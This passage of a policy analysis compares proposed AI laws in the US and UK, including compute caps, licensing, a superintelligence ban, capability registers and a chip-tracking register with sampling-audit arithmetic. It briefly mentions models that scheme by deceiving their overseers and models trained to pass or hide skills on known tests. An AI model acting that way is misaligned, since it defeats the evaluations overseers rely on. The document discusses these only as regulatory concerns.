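The ban on deployment also has no delayed start date, although the department has 90 days to set up the programme. For up to three months, developers would have to take part in a programme that did not yet exist, and a court might have to decide whether their releases were legal.

In this bill, "deploy" means giving access to people outside the developer's custody. The duty to take part in testing can begin when a developer takes steps towards a training run, but no provision stops the developer from using an untested model inside the company, for instance to do AI research. Within 360 days the Secretary must recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

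### Rationing compute in California

Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, SB 27, on 7 December 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would require large developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risks, research and serving customers. It would also cap the compute they use to build more capable systems. In *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, Mowshowitz (2026) also lists minimum spending on safety, a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research, and possibly limits on how fast capabilities may advance.

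The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which would set the caps, would need to know how much compute each company has and what the company does with it, but would not have to decide whether any particular model is safe. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. If it missed a quarter, the old cap would presumably continue, and developers could keep working under it. The delay before internal use requires no decision, and it covers an activity that S. 2938 does not.

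A cap expressed as a share has the weakness that the research it allows grows with the company's number of chips. If the limit is 20 per cent, a company with a million chips may use 200,000 for research, and one that doubles its chips to two million may use 400,000. Mowshowitz supports the bill but reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon, who likes other parts of it, is worried about fractional caps.

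SB 27 is one of several related bills. AB 1 would lower the threshold in California's existing law to 10^25 operations and place external evaluators inside the companies. SB 11 would impose a moratorium, which KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes as temporary and aimed at AI that improves itself.

### A pause, then a charter

H.R. 10538, the Sanders-Casar bill, would immediately pause work on AI systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies could develop or sell such systems only with a charter from the department. They would submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release, according to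 Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

If the department does not act, the answer is therefore no, both for a single application and for the whole industry. Congress could create the department but refuse to pay for its staff, prolonging the pause for years without voting for a ban. Supporters may think this is the right default, since officials who are not ready cannot approve applications without proper scrutiny. But the length of the pause would depend as much on budget disputes as on evidence about safety.

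The Secretary could adjust the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology changes and would have complete access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. An adjustable definition avoids the problem of a statutory threshold gradually becoming outdated, but it also lets one official decide who needs permission.

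A permanent ban on superintelligence overrides the charter system, so no company could get approval for such a system. Which systems the ban covers depends heavily on its wording. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan describes a system that beats humans in most domains or tasks. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that some existing models already meet the summary's definition, but would have a much harder time arguing that they meet Stan's.

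Accounts also differ on how the bill treats "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Roll Call reports a ban on systems that display them, whereas Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. A ban on any system able to deceive people would cover models already in use. According to the sponsors' summary, the agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which makes more sense if a developer can keep its model after fixing it.

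The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when its sponsors unveiled it, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). By November, with a Democratic majority incoming, Wilkins thought the bill was gaining support, though not yet among moderates.

### The British prohibition

ControlAI wrote the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, whom its *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes the introduced bill's definition of superintelligence, which differs from ControlAI's draft only in saying "capability" instead of "capabilities". The change has no legal effect, since British courts normally read the singular as including the plural.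 The clause numbers here are from the draft.

Clause 3 defines superintelligence as a system able to cause serious damage to national security by neutralising or getting round the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. Clause 7 makes it a crime to develop such a system intentionally or recklessly, and neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code is a defence. Developers cannot get a licence to do so, and because clause 11 binds the Crown, a government laboratory would not be exempt.

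A ban of this kind is hard to enforce as defined, because by the time a system can render the police ineffective, it is too late to prosecute its maker. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on the precursor clauses, which cover things that exist today.

Precursor resources are measurable inputs, and the minister must put compute on the list. Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is approaching superintelligence. The bill names four: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons, each without meaningful human direction. A precursor accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely. The one listed is automated AI research. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions against improving the precursor skills, such as filtering training data. Pursuing an accelerant would be a crime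 in itself.

Clauses 5 and 6 treat human involvement inconsistently. Under clause 5, a person's involvement does not count if it is "nominal or perfunctory". Clause 6 covers automated research only where nobody has approved its aims and methods before each material stage, and it has no equivalent wording on token approval. A laboratory could try to avoid clause 6 by letting AI systems plan its research and having an employee sign each stage without reading it. A court might reject such approval, but the drafters could have addressed the problem by repeating "nominal or perfunctory" in clause 6.

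These clauses also depend on regulations made by a minister. The Act would take effect three months after royal assent, but the draft sets no date for the regulations that list resources, skills and accelerants. Until the minister makes them, the offence of pursuing an accelerant would have no effect. Before prescribing precautions, the minister must give Parliament a statement of the dangers, how each precaution would reduce them, and why the precautions go no further than necessary. The minister must then review the statement at least every six months. Under the prohibition, officials would not have to judge applications, but they would still need to know a good deal about how models acquire dangerous skills.

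Few private members' bills become law (Pinsent Masons), and the government will not support this one. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government is looking at narrower measures on national security.

### What counts as a "material improvement"

Under clause 13(2), an improvement in a precursor skill is material if someone with relevant expertise would consider it "a meaningful increase" in the system's capacity. The regulations can specify test scores as evidence of a material improvement, but not as conclusive evidence.

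Suppose a developer tests two models on 100 independent hacking tasks, and the old one completes 40 and the new one 46. The standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the improvement could be luck. With 1,000 tasks and the same success rates, it falls to about 2 points, and the improvement is very probably real. Regulations could set a rule for deciding whether an improvement is real, but it would be harder to set one for deciding whether six points matter. The extra tasks might be trivial, or one of them might be the first successful attack on a well-defended network.

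The clause also doesn't specify the baseline for measuring the improvement. If the baseline is the developer's previous model, a company could make ten small improvements without any of them counting as material. If it is the untrained network at the start of the run, every useful model would fail.

This matters because material improvement appears in several places. Under clause 7, activities designed to produce a material improvement count as facilitating superintelligence. If one results by accident, the court presumes under clause 8 that there was a substantial risk, then asks whether a reasonable person with the same expertise would have gone ahead. A company that trains a better programming model will probably also make it better at finding security holes. A firm that builds an automated tool to test its clients' security is in a worse position, because it intends to improve that skill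 and the benefit to clients is no defence.

One reply is that courts decide such questions all the time with the help of experts. Doctors, lawyers and architects must use reasonable skill and care, and judges work out what that means from professional practice. Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which has examined liability for AI harms, expects the standard to evolve as professionals use AI. In criminal cases, English juries have convicted doctors of gross negligence manslaughter after hearing other doctors describe how far the treatment fell below an acceptable standard.

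This answers the complaint that no court could apply the clause, but it is less convincing on whether developers could follow it. Medicine has a long record of accepted practice, and under the usual English test a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, provided their view is logically defensible. Disagreement among experts thus tends to protect the doctor. Clause 13(2) refers to "a person with relevant expertise" but has no rule for when two such people disagree, as people who measure AI capabilities often would. In a criminal trial the doubt should favour the defendant. The result would probably be few convictions, with many companies acting cautiously and some taking the risk.

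It would help if the regulations named the comparison model and set a score below which no improvement counts as material. Experts would then only have to argue about the cases above it. ControlAI's draft also contains ordinary drafting errors. For example, clause 20 attaches a penalty to the minister's duty to review the precautions instead of to the offence two subsections later.

### Prohibition and licensing compared

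Under a licensing system, the developer has to show that its plan is acceptable before training starts, and an official has to decide whether to approve it. Once it has the licence, the developer knows that it is acting legally as long as it keeps to the terms. Under a prohibition, the developer decides for itself whether its plan is legal, and the state has to prove intent or recklessness afterwards. A prohibition therefore requires less work from officials at the start but more from investigators later.

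Prohibition has the clear advantage that nobody can lobby for an exception. An agency that issues permits will hear from applicants every day but rarely from the people its permits endanger. It may also find it awkward to withdraw a permit from a company it has already judged safe. A ban that binds the Crown prevents the government from licensing itself and creates no permits for large companies to hoard.

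But without a way to grant permission, every hard case becomes a dispute about definitions. The security firm in the example above has a respectable reason to improve a dangerous skill. A licensing authority could let it proceed on an isolated network with a few named users. The British bill offers no such route, so a court would have to either stretch the definition or convict the firm.

Licensing therefore suits capabilities with legitimate uses, while prohibition suits activities that no conditions would make acceptable, which is how ControlAI sees superintelligence. H.R. 10538 combines the two, with a ban at the top and charters below. ControlAI has also proposed training licences, so it evidently sees a use for both.

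### One application from start to finish

None of the bills sets out a complete permit procedure, but their provisions can be combined into one. The firm in the earlier example wants to run 20,000 H100s for 100 days, using about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below the 10^26 threshold in S. 2938 and the Great American AI Act draft, so neither would cover the model. Under H.R. 10538, the firm would need a charter.

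It starts with a declaration of who it is, where the chips are and how large the run will be. Suppose it plans a model with 500 billion parameters and 23 trillion tokens of training data. The formula C = 6ND gives

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.3 × 10^13) = 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP,

which agrees with the figure from the chips. If the firm had declared only half as much data, officials would have reason to ask what the chips were doing for the other half of the time. Reinforcement learning needs its own line in the declaration, because the formula for pretraining does not cover it.

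The plan comes next and describes the model's purpose, the data, the abilities the firm expects, who can access the weights and when the firm will stop to test. The risk frameworks in the draft Great American AI Act would supply much of this information, since they must cover the security of the weights and decisions about both internal and external use.

The developer submits a safety case with the plan. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Operators of offshore oil platforms in British waters must produce one. An oil company can describe its platform in detail before it starts pumping, whereas an AI developer can only estimate what its model will be able to do before training it. The developer should therefore base the first safety case mainly on containment, by showing that nobody can steal the weights, that the model cannot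 reach outside systems, and that the firm will notice a dangerous ability and stop training. A second safety case, submitted before release, can rely on tests of the finished model.

The firm then has to wait while the authority decides. At $2 per chip-hour, 20,000 idle chips cost $960,000 a day, so a 90-day review would cost about $86 million, nearly as much as the $96 million run. The firm could reduce the loss by renting out the chips or using them to serve customers, but it would still lose time. If methods improve sixfold a year, a competitor starting 90 days later would need about 36 per cent less compute for the same result.

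The rule on what happens when the authority misses its deadline deserves more attention than it gets. If an application succeeds automatically after 90 days, a firm can overwhelm the authority with documents and wait. If it fails automatically, a government can block a firm without giving reasons. A reasonable compromise is to prohibit the training run until the authority decides, but to let the applicant ask a court after the deadline to order a decision with reasons. The court would not approve the run itself. Small or routine applications could succeed automatically, as long as the authority kept the power to intervene later.

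A permit needs conditions that an inspector can check. For example, it might cap training compute at 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, require the firm to keep the weights at one named site, require tests after each quarter of the run, and forbid the firm from using the unfinished model for AI research. Developers change their methods during training, so the firm would also have to report major changes, but requiring a new permit for every change would stall the run.

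Monthly reports of the kind SB 27 requires would be too infrequent during training. The firm performs 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, so it could complete a run twice the EU's threshold between two reports. Weekly reports would reduce the operations performed between reports to about 5 × 10^24. Automatic logs would be better still if the authority could check them.

Suppose the test on day 50 shows that the model can break into well-defended networks. The British draft offers two responses. A suspension notice under clause 26 requires a reasonable belief that the firm has broken the rules or is likely to. An emergency direction under clause 29 can be given to a firm that has done nothing wrong, if a model's capability has reached or is approaching a dangerous level. It lasts up to six months, and the minister can renew it after giving Parliament reasons. A permit scheme needs the emergency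 direction because a firm can meet every permit condition and still produce a dangerous model.

Stopping the chips does not remove the danger, because the half-trained model is still on the firm's storage drives and another cluster could finish training it. The order to stop training has to cover the saved weights and state whether the firm must lock them away or delete them. Investigators will want to keep the weights as evidence, so somebody has to guard them.

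If all goes well, the permit expires when the run ends or reaches its ceiling. Further training requires a new application. The duty to protect the weights must continue after the permit expires, for as long as any copy exists.

### What a capability register contains

Early proposals for model registers focused on how developers built their models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser, Cheng and Hadfield, 2024) proposed national registers that would record a model's architecture, size, training compute and data. It also examined how useful the safety tests then available would be. It proposed to enforce registration mainly by forbidding other businesses to use unregistered models, so that a developer that did not register would lose its customers. This is a clever way to reach companies that sell to the public, but it does nothing about a developer that keeps its best model for its own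 use.

A capability register needs the same basic facts plus test results. The three bills that concern dangerous skills (S. 2938, H.R. 10538 and the British draft) provide a rough list of what to measure. All three include weapons development. S. 2938 adds self-replication, scheming (deceiving the people in charge) and automated AI development, and the British draft adds the ability to acquire money. An entry for the firm's new model might look like this.

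| Item | Purpose | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, model name, permit number | Shows who is responsible | Everyone |
| Digital fingerprint of the weights | Shows whether the model in use is the one tested | Authority, developer |
| Training compute and parent models | Reveals distillation and later training | Authority, developer |
| Level reached in each dangerous skill | Brings rules into effect | Everyone, in broad bands |
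| Detailed scores and test conditions | Allows comparison between models | Authority |
| Test questions | Not in the register | Testers only |

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. A test score is almost useless without the test conditions, because a model that fails a task in one minute may complete it in an hour or with better tools.

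The bills differ on who should test models. Under S. 2938, the Department of Energy would do it, with outside assessors where feasible. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the developer would hire a licensed auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to please the developer, though CAISI could withdraw the licence of an auditor that is not independent. The draft also protects auditors from claims for losses that a model causes after they have audited it. That may persuade more firms to do audits, but it removes one reason to do them carefully. California's AB 1 would embed evaluators in the companies, where they can see how staff use a model day to day. Testing by the authority is the safest choice for the register entries that trigger a stop order. Auditors and embedded evaluators could supply the other entries.

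Updates on individual models should follow tests at each agreed stage of training, before internal use and before release. Annual updates, the interval at which S. 2938 requires the Secretary to revise the plan for Congress, would be too infrequent, because the firm in the example could finish three runs in a year. Later updates could follow what the Great American AI Act draft calls a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as letting users fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding a feature. Testers should also retest older models periodically, because users find ways to get more out of them.

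The test questions have to be secret because a developer that knows them can train its model to pass, or to hide a skill. Detailed results also have to be secret, because a thief could use them to choose which model to steal. Clause 25 of the British draft lets inspectors test a model without the developer watching, and forbids the developer from keeping the test's design or detailed results. The minister may publish only general conclusions. Under S. 2938 the developer learns more, because the department must give it a report that clearly identifies the risks.

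Developers need something like that report, because they cannot repair a fault that nobody will describe to them. A company should also be able to use it to challenge a test result that leads to a stop order or a prosecution. An expert's conclusion, with the reasons withheld, is a poor basis for shutting down a run worth $96 million. The authority could disclose the evidence to the company's lawyers and experts in a closed hearing, then retire the questions it had revealed. It would have to write new questions after each challenge.

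The register should not include model weights, because a government archive holding every dangerous model's weights would be a highly valuable target for foreign intelligence services. S. 2938 allows the Secretary to request weights, and testing sometimes requires access to them, but testers can usually work at the developer's site.

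## Building a hardware register and keeping it accurate

The firm in the permit example declared 20,000 H100s. To check that it does not own 30,000, the authority needs a record of chips that doesn't depend on the firm's word alone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a register of chip owners and locations as highly feasible within a year, compared with two to five years for tamper-proof devices that would monitor what chips do. Keeping the register accurate is harder than setting it up, because entries go out of date whenever a chip changes hands or breaks, and some owners will have reasons not to correct them.

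### One chip from factory to scrap

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that every high-performance chip receive a cryptographic identifier at manufacture, either in the hardware or in the chip's built-in software. Anyone with the right equipment can copy a printed serial number onto another chip, but a secret key inside the chip is much harder to copy, and an inspector can test for it electronically. The table combines this scheme with similar proposals.

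| Step | Who reports | Identifier | Where the record can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Foundry, such as TSMC | Wafer number and count of working chips | A working chip leaves as a reject |
| Packaging | Packaging firm | Chip's serial number and key | Fewer chips come out than went in |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Chip number linked to server number | Customs papers list the server but not its chips |
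| Sale | Seller and buyer | Both numbers and the buyer's legal identity | The buyer is a shell company |
| Resale | Old and new owner | The same | Neither reports |
| Rental | Cloud provider | Customer's identity and amount of capacity | The customer is renting for someone else |
| Decommissioning | Owner and recycler | Chip number | The owner reports a working chip as scrap |

A foundry makes dozens of large chips on each wafer, a silicon disc, and some fail testing. The number of wafers therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of working chips. Tracking the high-bandwidth memory that the packaging firm attaches to each chip is a better check, because only three companies make this memory. If a packaging firm received memory for 100,000 chips and reported 95,000 finished ones, it would have to account for the remaining memory.

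After the first sale, the register depends on many more people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would make producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, and describes them as sophisticated enough to do so. That is true of Nvidia and the big server makers, but probably less true of second-hand server dealers. Buyers should have to confirm each transfer too, or a seller could invent a customer. They should also have to name the people who ultimately control them. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that a smuggler can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it.

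Owners could also hide sales by reporting working chips as scrapped. An earlier paper, CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), would require owners to report loss and destruction as well as resale. It estimates very roughly that 5 per cent of AI chips fail each year in heavy use. The firm with 20,000 H100s would then lose about 1,000 a year. If it reported 1,400, it could sell 400 working chips that the register listed as destroyed. The authority would struggle to show that 1,400 was suspicious, because nobody knows the normal failure rate well. According to figures that Rahman cites, Meta had 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. That is equivalent to about 17 per 100 chips a year, though a failure need not destroy a chip. It would be safer to require owners to hand dead chips to the manufacturer or a certified recycler, who would confirm the number.

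### Three sources of data

Manufacturers can report how many chips they made and who first bought them. Owners can declare which chips they hold, and cloud providers can report who rents them. Each source has gaps that the others can help fill.

Suppose manufacturers report that they have sold 120,000 chips into a country since its register opened. Owners declare 100,000 in use, exporters have sent 14,000 abroad and recyclers have confirmed 4,000 as scrap. That leaves 2,000 chips unaccounted for. Because the manufacturers' reports include serial numbers, officials can identify those chips and visit the last recorded owner of each. Ansari compares such a register to nuclear material accountancy, in which inspectors balance what enters a plant against what leaves it.

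Providers' returns can also reveal a mismatch between the number of chips a provider has registered and the number it reports. If a provider has registered 50,000 H100s, rents out 35,000, uses 6,000 itself and has 5,000 idle or under repair, it must account for the other 4,000. If it rents out 55,000, it either owns chips it has not declared or leases some from another company. Returns are also the only source that shows who is using the chips, so officials can use them to add up what one customer rents from several providers.

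A seller and buyer who collude can file matching false reports. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore propose that inspectors compare the register with factory output logs, customs and shipping papers, and purchase records from large cloud users. They also suggest keeping the register on a blockchain, a shared record that nobody can secretly alter. This would stop a corrupt official from rewriting an entry, but it would also preserve entries that were false when filed.

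### Returns from cloud providers

The returns required by clause 12 of ControlAI's British draft would cover any customer that takes more than a set proportion of a supplier's total capacity, and any material change in how the supplier distributes that capacity.

Setting the reporting threshold as a proportion of a provider's chips is a mistake. If the regulations set it at 5 per cent, a provider with a million H100s would not have to report a customer using 49,000 of them, enough for 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, while a provider with 200 would have to report a customer using 11. The minister could set a lower proportion for large providers, or ask to see their full customer records, but a fixed limit in H100-equivalents would be simpler.

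Providers need to record a customer's purpose only if they know it, and the clause does not require them to ask. Every provider, designated or not, must report a known or suspected offence, but one that asks few questions will have little reason to suspect anything. The draft partly addresses this by requiring the minister to publish guidance on warning signs. A provider that fails to comply without a reasonable excuse faces a civil penalty, and anyone who files false information to conceal something could go to prison for up to two years.

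The American government proposed stronger checks but did not finalise them. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) published a draft rule that would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule would also cover providers' foreign resellers. Providers would have had to report any transaction they knew could lead to a foreign customer training a large model useful for malicious hacking. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that "knowledge" included wilful blindness, which would have made this duty much harder to avoid than the British one. The rule relied partly on Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but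 not enacted.

Congress has since considered a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June 2026. It would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Honest providers might do so, but officials could conclude nothing from a provider's silence.

In November 2026, American export law imposed a binding duty on data centres to investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), they must find out whether customers belong to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule applies when a data centre gives such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim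 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count as one towards this limit.

The limit is low enough to be useful, but the rule does not create a general reporting system. It does not require a data centre to report a French or Californian customer, however many chips that customer rents. The rule adds one small piece of a hardware register, because sellers can send chips to American-owned companies in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil without a licence only if they report the shipments.

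Checking a customer once is not enough. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, finds that enhanced customer checks work well before a sale but cannot monitor buyers afterwards. They probably cannot monitor a tenant who passes the check and then sublets either. Banks have had to check their customers for decades. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite the $1.3 billion penalty that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 as evidence that governments can enforce such duties, but the case is also evidence that a large, closely regulated company can neglect them on a large scale.

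### How many chips to check

An authority does not need to inspect every chip to find out whether many are missing. If 1 per cent of 100,000 registered chips are gone, a single random check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on one that is present. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The audit will therefore find at least one missing chip with 95 per cent probability. CNAS gives the general formula:

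number of checks = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S),

where p is the probability of finding a missing chip, N the number missing and S the number on the register. With p = 0.95, N = 1,000 and S = 100,000, the answer is just over 298. If only 100 chips are missing, 300 checks will find one with a probability of just 26 per cent.

The number of checks needed to detect a given percentage of missing chips barely depends on the size of the register. But a hidden training run of a given size needs the same number of chips however large the world stock is, so as the stock grows, the authority must check more chips to offer the same protection. By the earlier estimate, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would need 2,900 H100s. If that many chips were missing from a world stock of 20.2 million, the authority would need about 21,000 checks to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

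The formula also assumes that inspectors choose each chip separately. If owners sell whole servers, picking 38 servers with eight chips each counts as 38 checks, not 304. If 1 per cent of servers are missing, 38 draws will find a missing server only 32 per cent of the time.

Shavit used similar reasoning to look for forbidden training. The chance that a sampled chip took part in a run is H/(aTC), where H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of operations a chip performs per day, T is the length of the run in days and C is the total number of chips. For a run of 10^25 FLOP over 100 days among 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the chance is 2.9 per cent, so about 100 checks would catch the run if every participating chip kept evidence. If only one in ten kept evidence, the authority would need about 1,000 checks.

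A missing chip may be the result of a clerical error rather than a crime. CNAS proposes investigating the chip's current and previous owners after a failed check. A sensible next step would be to check more of the same owner's chips, because clerical errors are unlikely to explain many missing chips.

### Why checks must be random and unannounced

CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before the chips went to China. A single inspection on an agreed date would find every chip if it took place before they were moved. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends inspecting at short notice and at random times, and checking a random sample of chip numbers that the inspectors choose. The owner then cannot borrow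 chips for the day or keep only the ones due to be checked.

Letting the party being checked draw the sample can be risky, as the example of American water utilities shows. Utilities must check a random sample of the pipes they have listed as free of lead. *Don't look now* (2026), a study of how the government pays for pipe replacement, observes that each utility draws its own sample and nobody outside can repeat the draw. When its crews cannot reach a pipe, the utility selects another, which gives it a way to avoid an address it would rather not dig up. It can also influence the sample beforehand, because pipes it has already confirmed by visual inspection are exempt.

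The study recommends that the people who dig should not also do the choosing, and the same rule would work for chips. A data centre's own technicians could remove the chips, as long as the authority picked the chip numbers and afterwards published how it had drawn them. If the owner could not produce a chip, the authority would record it as missing rather than accept a substitute.

CNAS suggests that owners post the chips selected for inspection to an American commercial office in their region, with a deadline too short for them to bring a chip back from China or Russia. Posting would be awkward for newer systems that build dozens of chips into one rack, so a visit would make more sense for those. CNAS would also inspect trusted cloud companies less often. That saves money, but every owner should face some chance of a check. Otherwise, trusted status becomes a privilege reserved for large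 firms.

Inspectors cannot find an unregistered chip by sampling from the register, no matter how many entries they check or how many chips an owner has hidden. To catch missing entries, stock auditors also pick items from the warehouse floor and look them up in the books. Inspectors could likewise scan every chip in a hall and look up its number in the register. This would expose unregistered chips at known sites, but finding those at hidden sites would require other methods.

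### Chips the register would miss

The register's largest gap on its first day would be the chips already in use. Manufacturers' sales records would identify many first buyers, but not people who bought second-hand. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, about 4.5 million frontier chips have no identified owner. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to find existing stockpiles at home and abroad while they still can. A government could open the register with a few months in which owners may declare old chips without penalty, then treat undeclared ones as contraband. Some chips would stay hidden, and Rahman warns that an evader could use old, unregistered chips to supplement newer ones.

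A second gap is that the register does not cover Chinese factories, which make AI chips for Huawei and others and have no duty to report to Washington or London. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China does not appear to have changed China's push to make its own AI hardware. Without production totals, officials abroad cannot calculate how many chips are missing. China also has foreign-made chips that may not appear in anyone's records. According to Epoch AI, alleged diversions and losses reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A national register therefore reveals little about unauthorised training in China unless China agrees to keep one too.

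Consumer graphics cards are a smaller problem because they lack the high-bandwidth memory of data-centre chips. Gamers buy them in huge numbers, so registering each one would cost a great deal and intrude on people's privacy for little gain. CNAS would also exempt purchases of eight or fewer data-centre chips, as long as such sales remain a small part of the market. A buyer could still acquire about 2,900 chips through 363 orders of eight, so retailers should keep records of exempt sales and report repeat customers.

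Small sites are harder to deal with. Rahman (2026) found through modelling that a determined developer could complete a training run above existing thresholds by using dispersed hardware that falls below the reporting limits, though at extra cost.

### Closing the gaps

Lower registration thresholds would cover more sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests registering data centres that draw more than one megawatt, roughly the power used by 1,000 H100s, even if they have no AI chips yet. There are thousands or tens of thousands of such data centres. The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover far more sites. Rahman would add a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s, and estimates that this would make an illicit run of 10^25 FLOP about 50 per cent more expensive. Most research workstations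 and film-rendering farms would remain exempt.

Tracking each chip from the factory is the better remedy, because a chip stays on the register even if it ends up at a small site. Electronic location checks could later confirm the entries. A refundable deposit would give owners a reason to keep the register up to date. For example, the manufacturer could pay $2,000 for each $40,000 chip, and the authority could refund $400 a year to the chip's registered owner. Officials could then look for chips whose refunds went unclaimed.

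*The Closing Window* favours limiting direct sales to small buyers and giving them access through the cloud instead. This would keep chips in a few large data centres and make the register much easier to maintain, but it would also force small developers to rent from companies that may compete with them. Registering small buyers would be more work for officials, but it is fairer than refusing to sell to them.

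A large secret project needs people to buy, install and repair its equipment, and any of them could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate has passed, would use a similar model for export violations, and Rahman wants one for unauthorised training as well. Clause 24 of the British draft would require secure, anonymous channels and make retaliation a crime. But it protects people who report "offences", and merely leaving chips off a return carries a civil penalty under clause 21, so an employee might have to prove deliberate concealment to be sure of protection. The drafters could fix this by also protecting people who report breaches of clause 12.

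Financial records can help auditors find unregistered chips because chips are expensive. At about $25,000 each, 2,900 H100s cost $72.5 million before servers and networking. Banks already look for customers who split large payments to avoid reporting rules, and auditors could look for the same pattern in chip purchases. They could also compare the register with tax returns. A company that deducts the cost of 5,000 chips but has registered only 2,000 has made a false statement to one authority or the other.

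These methods work better against companies than against states. Rahman rates a chip register with location checks as highly effective against private evaders and moderately effective against states. Rahman also rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private evaders, but gives them a low rating against states because a government can hide its spending and silence its staff.

### Cost, trade secrets and security

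A hardware register would cost little to run. CNAS estimated in 2023 that a pilot would cost less than $1 million and a full programme $10 million to $12 million a year. The programme was designed to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting within six months that 10,000 chips had gone missing. That takes about 460 checks a year for a register of a million chips and about 9,300 for one of 20.2 million. At CNAS's unit costs, the programme would then cost about $13 million a year. A register of that size would also need more staff to correct entries, but even several times $13 million would be less than the cost of renting hardware for one training run of 10^26 FLOP.

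Owners would also have to train staff, link their stock systems to the register and interrupt some work for inspections. CNAS expects inspections to require a tenth to a hundredth as many chip replacements as ordinary breakdowns do. This is a minor nuisance for a large data centre, but the paperwork would be more of a burden for a university department with 24 chips. Small owners should therefore have a short form and an annual deadline.

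Trade secrets are a more serious objection. A competitor who knew how many chips a company had ordered, and when they would arrive, could guess when its next model was due. The British draft would publish the names of regulated providers but not their returns. Clauses 12 and 37 allow officials to use the information only for their duties under the Act or to investigate offences under it. This protects companies, but it would also prevent the competition authority from using the returns to investigate a dominant cloud provider, which the draft should allow. The draft should also let customers send their plans directly to the authority, so that they don't have to reveal those plans to a provider that builds rival models.

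A complete list of AI chips and their addresses would attract thieves, saboteurs and foreign spies, because much of this information is not public now. The authority could reduce the damage from a leak by storing owners' names and site addresses in separate systems, logging every search and publishing only national totals. Auditors need only the chip numbers to draw a sample. They could request the address of each selected chip just before the visit, so no inspector would need a copy of the whole register.

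## Checking where registered chips are and what they are used for

Inspectors can confirm a register entry by visiting the chip, but its owner can ship it abroad soon after they leave. Engineers have looked for ways to check a chip's location remotely and often. The most developed method measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return, and Congress may soon let the Commerce Department require it for exported chips. Finding out what a chip is computing is much harder than finding out where it is.

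### Measuring distance by signal delay

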